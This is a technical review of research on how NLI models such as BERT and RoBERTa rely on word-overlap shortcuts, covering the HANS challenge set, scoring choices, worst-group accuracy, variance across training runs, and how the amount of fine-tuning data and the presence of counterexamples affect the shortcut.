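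They tested four models trained on MultiNLI: Decomposable Attention, ESIM, the smaller BERT model, and SPINN, a network that combines words according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. All four got at least 93% of the entailed pairs right for every shortcut, but almost none of the non-entailed ones:

| Model | MultiNLI | Non-entailed, lexical overlap | Non-entailed, subsequence | Non-entailed, constituent |
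|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores differed widely between templates, which the averages don't show. BERT scored 39% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object. Adding HANS-like examples to its training data raised its scores to about 100%, so it could learn the distinctions.

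The models' errors were almost all on non-entailed pairs, as expected if they relied on the three shortcuts. Sentence difficulty does not explain this pattern either, because crowd workers given a sample of HANS did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Their overall average was 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study had found for MultiNLI. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%.

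### Scoring three labels as two

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a non-entailed pair was neutral or contradictory. For example, "The judge helped the actor" is strictly neutral toward "The actor helped the judge", since both may have helped. But a reader could take the first sentence to imply that only the judge helped, which would make the pair a contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI choose among three labels, so McCoy and colleagues took the model's most probable label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

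This changes what a random guesser would score. A model that chooses each of the three labels a third of the time will answer "entailment" for a third of the pairs and give an answer that counts as non-entailment for the other two thirds. It will therefore be right on 33% of the entailed pairs and 67% of the non-entailed ones. Since HANS has equally many of each, its overall accuracy is (33% + 67%) ÷ 2 = 50%. Very different behaviour can produce the same overall score:

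| Behaviour | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among three labels | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Always answers "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "neutral" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| BERT, average of the three shortcuts | 97% | 12% | 55% |

BERT's overall score is only five points above that of a random guesser, but its separate scores on entailed and non-entailed pairs show that it was not choosing labels at random. It scored 12% on non-entailed pairs, where a random guesser with three labels would score 67%. The original study gives the chance level as 50%, which applies to a guesser with two labels.

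A higher score on the non-entailed half alone does not show that a model has improved, because the model can raise that score just by answering "entailment" less often. Rajaee and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of BERT with two methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. One, *product of experts*, trains the main model together with a weak model meant to absorb the superficial features. The other continues training on *forgettable examples*, which a simple model either never learned or learned and later got wrong.

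| Training method | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.5% | 29.3% | 63.9% |
| Product of experts | 71.6% | 62.2% | 66.9% |
| Forgettable examples | 91.8% | 55.9% | 73.8% |

Product of experts has the best score on the non-entailed pairs, more than twice that of ordinary fine-tuning. But it loses 27 points on the entailed pairs, so its overall gain is only three points. The method based on forgettable examples distinguishes the two kinds of pair better, but a study that reported only the non-entailed pairs would rank product of experts first.

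The result can also depend on how "neutral" and "contradiction" are merged into "non-entailment". One rule takes the model's most probable label and counts either of those two as non-entailment. Another adds their probabilities and compares the sum with the probability of entailment. If a model gave entailment 40% and the other labels 30% each, the first rule would count its answer as entailment and the second as non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues found little difference in practice, because their models almost always gave one label more than 50%. The choice would matter more for models with less confident predictions, such as those trained on very few examples.

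### Single-word substitutions

Word overlap is also high when the hypothesis differs from the premise by one word. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) presents a challenge set of 8,193 such pairs. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg took premises from the SNLI training set and replaced a word with a synonym or a more general term to create entailments, or with an incompatible word to create contradictions. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar" under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. Every replacement word occurs in the SNLI training data, and crowd workers checked the labels.

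People should find these pairs easier than the SNLI test set, since Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. But models trained on SNLI did much worse on them, with accuracy falling from 87.9% to 65.6% for ESIM and from 84.7% to 51.9% for Decomposable Attention. ESIM labeled 99.7% of the synonym pairs correctly, but only 21.0% of those that exchanged ordinal numbers, such as "fifth" and "16th", and 3.3% of those that exchanged planets.

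The overlap shortcut would produce these errors, but the models may also have lacked the necessary vocabulary knowledge. Glockner and colleagues tested this with KIM, a version of ESIM that has access to WordNet, a database of relations between words. KIM scored 83.5%, only 5.1 points below its SNLI score, so missing vocabulary knowledge was a large part of the problem. HANS gives clearer evidence of a shortcut because its pairs can be solved with grammar and a few common words.

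The study also shows how much specific training data ESIM needed. For each pair of exchanged words, the researchers counted the SNLI contradictions with one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with the same word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

A few relevant examples made a large difference, though word pairs that are common in SNLI may also be easier for other reasons. Adding MultiNLI to the training data raised ESIM's score on the challenge set from 65.6% to 74.9%. Adding SciTail, a much smaller set made from science exams, raised it only to 67.7% and lowered the scores of the other two models tested. Glockner and colleagues attribute the gain from MultiNLI to its larger size, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the number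 of examples from that of their content.

This challenge set also needs separate scores for each label. Contradictions make up 87% of it, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would outperform even KIM. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend using it only alongside the ordinary SNLI test.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Artificial sentences make it easy to isolate a shortcut, but a model may behave differently on them than on ordinary text. Researchers can instead divide ordinary test data into groups by label and by the feature a shortcut would use. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this for negation in MultiNLI in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They counted a hypothesis as negated if it contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Dividing each of the three labels into examples with and without negation gave six groups.

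*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (correct predictions in *g* ÷ examples in *g*)

A rare group has little effect on average accuracy but can still determine worst-group accuracy. The smallest group, entailments with a negated hypothesis, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about 74 of them, too few to measure accuracy precisely. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined MultiNLI's training and development data and set aside 30% for testing, a share that should include about 900 examples from this group.

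A BERT model trained until it reached at least 99.9% accuracy in every group of the training data scored 82.5% on average on the test data, but only 65.7% in the worst group. It had fitted even the rare training examples without learning a rule that worked equally well for new ones, so high training accuracy on counterexamples does not show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

Part of the gap could exist because some groups are harder. Sagawa and colleagues tested a remedy called *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which minimises the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. Group DRO made little difference when they trained BERT to near-perfect training accuracy. When they stopped after three passes through the data, it raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training of the same length. Average accuracy fell from 82.8%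 to 81.4%. Much of the original gap was therefore avoidable and not due to harder examples.

A disadvantage of grouping is that someone has to choose the feature first. For example, the list of four negation words omits "not", so a hypothesis that contains "not" but none of the listed words counts as having no negation. A good worst-group score shows only that a model does well in the groups the researchers defined.

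### Bias at low word overlap

Grouping test examples by word overlap reveals a bias that cannot be detected with HANS, because every HANS hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on all of SNLI, with the examples grouped by overlap. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, as in HANS.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
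|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| 0% | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The strong preference for "entailment" almost disappears when even one word of the hypothesis is missing from the premise. At low overlap, the model tends to make the opposite error and reject many true entailments, which Rajaee and colleagues call the *reverse word-overlap bias*. RoBERTa showed the same pattern. When the overlap was above zero but under 20%, its accuracy was 68.6% on entailed pairs and 96.0% on non-entailed pairs.

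Some of the decline may reflect difficulty, since recognising an entailment with no shared words requires more knowledge than recognising one made by deleting words. Some examples may also be mislabelled, which Rajaee and colleagues say is especially likely in the rare groups. Even so, a HANS score alone would overstate how much of the overlap problem some methods solve. Product of experts, forgettable examples and longer fine-tuning all reduced the bias at full overlap, which HANS tests, to some extent, but had little effect on the bias at low overlap.

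### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary test data usually also do better on other datasets, so a higher out-of-distribution score may only mean that a model is better at NLI in general. *Effective robustness* removes this effect by comparing models with the same in-distribution accuracy. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes the concept from research on image classification and counts the model with the higher out-of-distribution accuracy in such a comparison as having higher effective robustness.

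Two models rarely have exactly the same in-distribution accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore train each on samples of different sizes and interpolate between the results. The following invented numbers show how the method works:

| Model | Training examples | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 76% | 60% |
| A | 50,000 | 80% | 64% |
| A | 400,000 | 84% | 70% |
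| B | 400,000 | 78% | 67% |

With 400,000 examples each, A has higher out-of-distribution accuracy than B, 70% compared with 67%. But effective robustness compares models at equal in-distribution accuracy, and B's is only 78%. A would reach 78% halfway between its first two rows, where its out-of-distribution accuracy would be about 62%. B's is about five points higher, so B has the higher effective robustness.

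Model A is the best choice for accuracy on the new data, but the second comparison is more useful for judging which model transfers more of what it has learned. Neither ranking identifies a shortcut, because the datasets may also differ in vocabulary or labelling conventions.

Liu and colleagues also test on HANS, with the same merging of labels. Overall accuracy on HANS could stay at 50% as the amount of training data increases, even if a model went from random guessing to relying completely on overlap. The change would show only in the separate scores, with accuracy rising from 33% to 100% on the entailment half and falling from 67% to 0% on the non-entailment half.

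### Differences between training runs

All these measures describe a particular trained model, and repeating the training can produce a very different one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples differed. The resulting models were nearly identical on ordinary test data but not on HANS:

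| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 1 point |
| Non-entailed, lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Non-entailed, subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Non-entailed, constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

Any two of the models gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the MultiNLI development examples, but the models' accuracy on examples that swap the subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. Not every BERT model trained on MultiNLI therefore does as badly on these examples as the 0% in the first HANS study. Other weaknesses varied much less between models. No model scored above 4% on non-entailed passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers".

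McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random differences decide which one a model reaches. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, and they expect that repeating the pretraining as well could increase the variation.

Such variation can easily hide an effect of training-set size or be mistaken for one. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2), even if the training conditions are equally good. Averaging three runs per condition reduces this to about 10 points, and averaging ten reduces it to about 5. If accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rose from 28% to 40% with a larger training set in a study with three runs per condition, the increase could easily be due to chance.

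## The view that more task data teaches the shortcut

In MultiNLI, 89% of the pairs with full word overlap are entailments, so the training examples mostly reward a model for predicting entailment from overlap. A pretrained model that does not use this shortcut at first could therefore learn it from labelled examples. Researchers can test this with zero-shot models by measuring their reliance on overlap before fine-tuning and again after fine-tuning on increasing numbers of examples.

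Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment with RoBERTa-large in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They found that the zero-shot model relied less on word overlap than the fine-tuned models, whose reliance grew with the number of labelled examples.

### Fine-tuning with prompts

RoBERTa is an encoder that learned to fill in hidden words during pretraining, not to write answers, so Utama and colleagues turned each NLI pair into a sentence with a gap, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." They used the model's probabilities for "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the gap as its probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

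Fine-tuning then trains the model to assign the right word a higher probability. It adds no new output layer, so the model can already do the task to some extent when fine-tuning starts.

The training samples had 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label, for a total of 48 to 1,536. The researchers drew five random samples of each size and took the median result. They tested the MultiNLI models on HANS and the SNLI models on the Scramble Test, a challenge set of comparisons. In the Scramble Test, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman", although both sentences use the same words.

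| Test | Zero-shot | After 512 examples per label |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 51.1% | 84.3% |
| HANS | 62.6% | 54.8% |
| SNLI | 49.7% | 88.1% |
| Scramble Test | 64.7% | 50.1% |

The change was greatest on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Median accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell below 10%, while accuracy on the entailed pairs reached 100%.

The 100 BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues show that a median of five runs can be unreliable on these pairs. But Utama and colleagues also saw HANS accuracy fall with three other prompts, from about 62% to between 53% and 56%, and with the smaller RoBERTa and both sizes of BERT, which all ended at about 50%. The decline is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Large language models can show a similar effect. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) reports lower accuracy on difficult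 NLI datasets after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

The number of examples the shortcut requires is less clear. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned the same RoBERTa model with the same prompt on 16 MultiNLI examples per label. Averaged over three runs, it scored 98.7% on the entailed HANS pairs and 7.4% on the non-entailed ones, or about 53% overall. This is slightly lower than the 54.8% that Utama and colleagues obtained with 32 times as many examples.

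Kavumba and colleagues also shuffled the words within each test sentence. On the lexical overlap pairs, accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 92.3% for entailment and from 9.3% to 6.8% for non-entailment, so the model was hardly using word order. Training on 16 SNLI examples per label had a weaker and much more variable effect. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points. In MultiNLI, at least, most of the damage may occur within the first 48 examples, in which case the next 1,500 would add little.

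### Examples or training steps

A larger training set also means more weight updates if the number of passes through the data stays the same. Utama and colleagues tested whether the extra updates, rather than the extra examples, caused the decline by training on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 passes and on 512 per label for one to nine passes.

Utama and colleagues used batches of eight examples, so one pass takes 12 updates with the smaller set and 192 with the larger. After 192 updates, which is sixteen passes through the smaller set and one through the larger, the model trained on the smaller set still had the higher overall HANS accuracy. With both sets, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs dropped in the early passes and then changed little. They concluded that the number of examples mattered more than the number of updates.

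This holds only when training is short. In nine passes through 1,536 examples, a model sees about 13,800 examples, counting repeats, which is 3.5% of what it would see in a single pass through MultiNLI.

### Lost knowledge or too few counterexamples

Utama and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. Fine-tuning may damage knowledge the model acquired in pretraining (*catastrophic forgetting*). A small training sample also contains few or no counterexamples, so little or nothing in it discourages the shortcut.

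To test the first explanation, they penalised the model for moving its weights away from their pretrained values. The quantity to minimise was

L = α L_FT + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, θᵢ is a current weight and θᵢ* is its pretrained value. The researchers set λ to 5,000, so a single weight that moves by 0.01 adds 0.25 to the penalty before the multiplication by 1 − α. The value of α increases during training and passes 0.5 after 60% of the updates. The penalty is therefore strongest at the beginning, and the labelled examples have more influence later.

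They compared this with *freezing*, which keeps some layers of the network as they were after pretraining. RoBERTa's larger version has 24 layers. All the models in the table were trained on 512 examples per label.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3% | 54.8% | 88.1% | 50.1% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 82.7% | 60.2% | 87.6% | 55.4% |
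| First 6 layers frozen | 84.2% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 50.1% |
| First 12 layers frozen | 83.5% | 54.3% | 87.1% | 50.5% |
| First 18 layers frozen | 76.5% | 61.6% | 84.5% | 45.3% |

The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and lowered the MultiNLI score by 1.6 points. It added no counterexamples, so their scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. The result supports the idea that fine-tuning damages useful knowledge, but a penalty on all weight changes also makes it harder to learn anything new, including the shortcut. The model might do better on HANS because it learned less of the shortcut, even if ordinary fine-tuning destroys no knowledge.

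Preserving part of the network by freezing layers is evidently not enough. Freezing 18 layers helped on HANS but lowered accuracy on the Scramble Test, and freezing fewer layers helped little or not at all.

Experiments with *adapters* also count against a simple version of the lost-knowledge explanation. An adapter is a small network inserted into a pretrained model and trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained models with adapters on all of MultiNLI and compared them with ordinarily fine-tuned models. For the larger RoBERTa, MultiNLI accuracy was about 90% with either method, but HANS accuracy was 75.9% with adapters and 80.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. For the smaller RoBERTa, HANS accuracy was 57.2% with adapters and 73.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

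If overwritten weights were the main problem, the adapter models should have done better. But each result comes from only one run, and an adapter can still change how the network uses its stored knowledge.

The second explanation is based on the training data. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) describes the overlap heuristic as one that "almost never makes incorrect predictions" in MultiNLI. MultiNLI contains counterexamples, but so few that a small random sample may include none.

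Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested the effect of training without counterexamples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to 391,722 MultiNLI examples, then on 18,020 to 73,080 examples written by another Llama-2 model. In one version of the added data, all entailed pairs had full word overlap and no other pairs did. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS dropped towards zero as training on this version continued.

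This shows that task data can teach the shortcut even to a much larger model, but the data were very different from MultiNLI, where only 1.6% of the entailed pairs have full overlap. The experiment therefore combined a lack of counterexamples with a very large increase in supporting examples. When Zhang and Pavlick added an unselected sample of the machine-written data, only one of their six starting models clearly lost accuracy on HANS while gaining accuracy on MultiNLI, so more data did not reliably strengthen the shortcut when its composition was closer to normal.

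### Using a small training sample to find shortcuts

If a small sample is enough for a model to learn a shortcut, a model trained on such a sample can help locate the examples that teach the shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) built a detector on this principle in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*.

They first tested the principle with an artificial shortcut. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the MultiNLI training pairs, with 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the version of the dataset. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT model and tracked its accuracy on two test sets, one where the number was always right and one where it was always wrong.

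Early in training, the model scored 100% on the first test set and almost 0% on the second because it was predicting from the number alone. The effect was clearest when the number was most reliable, but it occurred even when 40% of the numbers were misleading.

For the real detector, Utama and colleagues wanted a model that was right about 60% to 70% of the time but nearly always confident, so that its probabilities would separate the examples clearly. They trained BERT on 2,000 random MultiNLI pairs for three passes. A single pass through 5,000 pairs was less suitable because the model gave most of its answers a probability of only about 40%.

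The detector then labels the remaining training pairs. If it gives the correct label a high probability, the pair is probably one that a shortcut can solve. The simplest way to use this information is to give each pair a weight in the training of the main model:

weight = 1 − (detector's probability for the correct label)

A pair with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05 and has almost no effect, while a pair with a probability of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.90. The detector also works with product of experts and with *confidence regularisation*, which *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) introduced. Confidence regularisation keeps every pair but makes the target probabilities more even where a shortcut would work. For example, if the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, targets of 90%, 5% and 5% become about 40%, 30% and 30%.

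The table compares the small-sample detector with a detector designed to recognise word overlap. The scores are for HANS, where ordinary fine-tuning of BERT reached 61.5%.

| Training method | Overlap detector | Small-sample detector |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted examples | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% |

The small-sample detector was about as useful, although nobody had designed it to look for overlap. This is good evidence that 2,000 examples are enough for BERT to learn the overlap shortcut.

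Ten further detectors were each trained on a different sample. Nine of them also did better on pairs where a shortcut works, while the tenth failed to learn and guessed at random. The nine scored 79% to 85% on pairs that a simple overlap classifier gets right and 56% to 59% on the pairs it gets wrong. When the pairs were split by whether a hypothesis-only classifier gets them right, the nine scored 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%.

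These gaps do not show that a small training set causes more reliance on shortcuts than a large one. Gururangan and colleagues found that ESIM, trained on the full dataset, had a similar gap of 27 points between the easy and hard subsets of matched MultiNLI.

### Which features a model learns first

The detector works because shortcuts are among the first things a model learns. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) attributes this to frequency. Learning a common feature reduces the loss on many examples, so a model learns it quickly, while rare features reduce the remaining loss only gradually. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also reports that models learn easy but unreliable features early, and that longer fine-tuning can improve generalisation.

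*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports the same order in image classification. A classifier trained on coloured digits relied first on colour, which was the shortcut, and only later on the digits' shape.

This order supports the view that more task data teaches the shortcut, but mainly for the first examples. If a model learns overlap from the first 2,000 examples and grammar from the next 200,000, its reliance on overlap will rise and then fall. The early peak in the artificial experiment also came from a single training run on the full dataset, so it shows what BERT learns first but not what BERT would have learned by the end of training on a smaller dataset.

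A model that has avoided a shortcut can apparently still learn it later if the examples that support it regain their influence. In a test on paraphrases, Utama and colleagues gradually restored full weight to the examples that their detector had down-weighted. By the end of training, accuracy on the challenge set had returned to the level of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Chance levels and larger training sets

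Relative to chance, the zero-shot RoBERTa model was about equally good at HANS and MultiNLI, and not unusually good at pairs with high overlap. It scored 62.6% on HANS, where chance is 50%, and 51.1% on MultiNLI, where chance is 33.3%. It therefore covered 25% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on HANS, and 27% on MultiNLI. After fine-tuning, the figures were 10% for HANS and 76% for MultiNLI, so performance on HANS still declined after adjusting for chance.

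Utama and colleagues' method of merging the labels may exaggerate the decline on non-entailed pairs. They added the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction", which favours "non-entailment" when a model is unsure. Zero-shot predictions are often uncertain, and fine-tuning makes the model more confident. Some of the drop to below 10% could come from this increase in confidence alone.

Overall HANS accuracy, which favoring one answer does not raise, still fell by 7.8 points. The model might still be able to tell the pairs apart, however, because it could give non-entailed pairs a lower probability of entailment than entailed pairs, but one still above 50%.

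A more serious limitation is that the curves end at 1,536 examples, or 0.4% of MultiNLI. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned the same RoBERTa model on the full dataset and obtained average HANS accuracies of 80% and 82% with two different training programs, far above the zero-shot score of 62.6%. The absence of a prompt is unlikely to explain the difference, because Utama and colleagues also fine-tuned without a prompt on 512 examples per label and reached only 52.6%.

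Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, give separate scores for the lexical overlap pairs after one and six passes through MultiNLI. Each is the median of six runs:

| Model | Passes | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, larger | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
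| RoBERTa, smaller | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| BERT, smaller | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT, smaller | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% |

The larger RoBERTa had largely overcome the shortcut after one pass, while the smaller one mostly stopped relying on it after six. BERT's improvement is less convincing, because it mainly became less likely to answer "entailment" and its average over both kinds of pair rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%.

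More passes over the training data helped RoBERTa here but not in the experiment with 1,536 examples. This would be expected if the limit is a lack of counterexamples, since repeating a small sample adds no new ones. The evidence that task data teach the shortcut is therefore strong from the first few dozen examples up to 1,536, but for RoBERTa it does not extend to the full dataset.

Between these sizes, accuracy may not improve steadily. Bhargava and colleagues trained the larger RoBERTa on selections of MultiNLI that favoured examples it found hard. It did well on both MultiNLI and HANS with about 25% of the data, but lost its accuracy on HANS when they added another 13%. They could not find a similarly good selection for BERT. They chose the examples by difficulty, so the added data may have differed in kind from the earlier data, and the result does not show that quantity alone caused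 the loss.

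## The view that more data helps by supplying counterexamples

The largest samples in Utama and colleagues' experiment had 1,536 MultiNLI pairs. A random sample of that size contains about three non-entailed pairs with full word overlap, while the whole training set contains several hundred. A model that can learn from such counterexamples could therefore overcome a shortcut when trained on the full dataset, even if it would keep the shortcut after training on a small sample. Tu and colleagues provide the main evidence that pretrained models can do this.

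### Counterexamples in MultiNLI

Tu and colleagues counted 727 neutral or contradictory pairs in the MultiNLI training set in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had counted only 261. The two papers describe the criterion in nearly the same way, so the difference may come from how each team treated punctuation, capital letters or word forms. By either count, these pairs make up less than 0.2% of the training set.

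Some of the counterexamples resemble HANS pairs. In one, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". In another, the premise is that Enron executives were free to exercise their stock options, and the hypothesis is only that they were free to exercise.

McCoy and colleagues thought that such cases were probably too rare to keep a model from learning the shortcuts. But SPINN, which receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, did better than ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data. They took this as a sign that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts and that a suitable model can use it. Tu and colleagues proposed that pretraining also makes a model better at using this evidence.

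### Scores with and without pretraining

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI for up to 20 passes and kept the version with the best accuracy on the ordinary development set. They also trained a BERT model from random weights, without any pretraining. The scores are averages of five runs:

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller, from scratch | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
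| BERT, smaller | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, larger | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The model without pretraining performed at chance on HANS, even though its training data included the same 727 counterexamples. ESIM, which also has no pretraining of this kind, scored 49.1%.

Pretraining could have helped in two ways. It may have given the models enough grammatical information to reject the non-entailed HANS pairs without any counterexamples in the training data. Or the models may have still needed counterexamples, but far fewer than a model that starts from random weights. Their HANS scores would depend on the counterexamples in MultiNLI only in the second case.

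### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues tested this by taking counterexamples out of the training set:

1. They calculated the word overlap of every neutral and contradictory pair.
2. They sorted these pairs from the highest overlap to the lowest.
3. They removed increasing numbers of pairs from the top of the list, fine-tuned the models on the remaining data and tested them on HANS.
4. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen training pairs instead.

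Accuracy on HANS fell for every pretrained model as more of the high-overlap pairs were removed, but stayed at its original level when random pairs were removed instead. After 6.4% was removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance and no better than models without pretraining. The larger RoBERTa did slightly better than the others.

It is unclear what the 6.4% is a percentage of. Tu and colleagues call it a percentage of the counterexamples in their text, but in the caption of the corresponding graph they describe the removed part as a small fraction of the training data. If they removed 6.4% of the 727 pairs with full overlap, they took out only about 47 and left 680, which is unlikely to have reduced accuracy to chance. If the 6.4% is of the whole training set, they removed about 25,000 pairs, and if it is of all the non-entailed pairs, about 17,000.

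If either of the larger figures is correct, the training data lost all 727 full-overlap pairs and many thousands of others with somewhat lower overlap, so the collapse cannot be due to the 727 pairs alone. Pairs in which one or two hypothesis words are missing from the premise may also teach a model that high overlap is not enough for entailment.

The experiment still answers the question about pretraining, because pretrained models that could reject the HANS pairs from general knowledge of grammar should have kept most of their accuracy. Tu and colleagues concluded that pretraining does not let models extrapolate to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data, but helps them generalise from rare ones. This conclusion applies to models fine-tuned on data where the shortcut is nearly always right, and training on such data strongly favours ignoring whatever grammar the models know.

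### Why counterexamples take longer to learn

The smaller BERT model's accuracy on the MultiNLI development set stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues found a similar delay within MultiNLI when they separately tracked non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap. Development accuracy on these pairs levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for all pairs. Training loss on the high-overlap, non-entailed pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

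The delay is likely due in part to how rare the counterexamples are. With batches of 32 examples, only about one update in 17 includes any of the 727 full-overlap counterexamples, and the other examples in the batch outnumber them. The counterexamples also contribute little to the total loss at first. Suppose that they are 0.2% of the data and have an average loss of 3, while the other examples have an average loss of 0.6. The counterexamples then account for 1% of the total loss. Once the model has learned the other examples and their average loss has fallen to 0.02, the same counterexamples account for 23%, so further reductions in the loss depend more on getting them right.

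Stopping after three passes can therefore hide most of the benefit. The first HANS study reached 53.8% overall accuracy with the smaller BERT model, while Tu and colleagues reached 62.5% with longer training. The corresponding MultiNLI scores were 84.0% and 84.5%, so a researcher looking only at ordinary test accuracy would have little reason to continue training. Tu and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use in-distribution accuracy alone to decide when to stop training.

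Longer training also improved HANS accuracy in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), which tested whether BERT benefits from Abstract Meaning Representations, graphs of who does what to whom in a sentence. With ordinary text and three passes through the training data, BERT's average HANS accuracy over ten runs was 52%, and it answered "entailment" for about 95% of the pairs. An appendix reports that training for more than ten passes at the same learning rate brought a significant improvement in all settings, with or without the graphs, but it gives no scores for the longer training.

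However, the number of passes does not explain every difference between studies. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned the same BERT model with two training programs and obtained HANS accuracies of 54% and 69%. The higher score was an average of 16 runs of only four passes each. They attributed the difference to the implementation, since the architecture was the same, and suggested that batch size may have contributed to the greater variation between runs.

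The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, also matters. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2021) reached 62.9% with the smaller BERT model after only three passes, but their learning rate was two and a half times that of Tu and colleagues. Three passes at the higher rate can change the weights roughly as much as seven or eight at the lower one.

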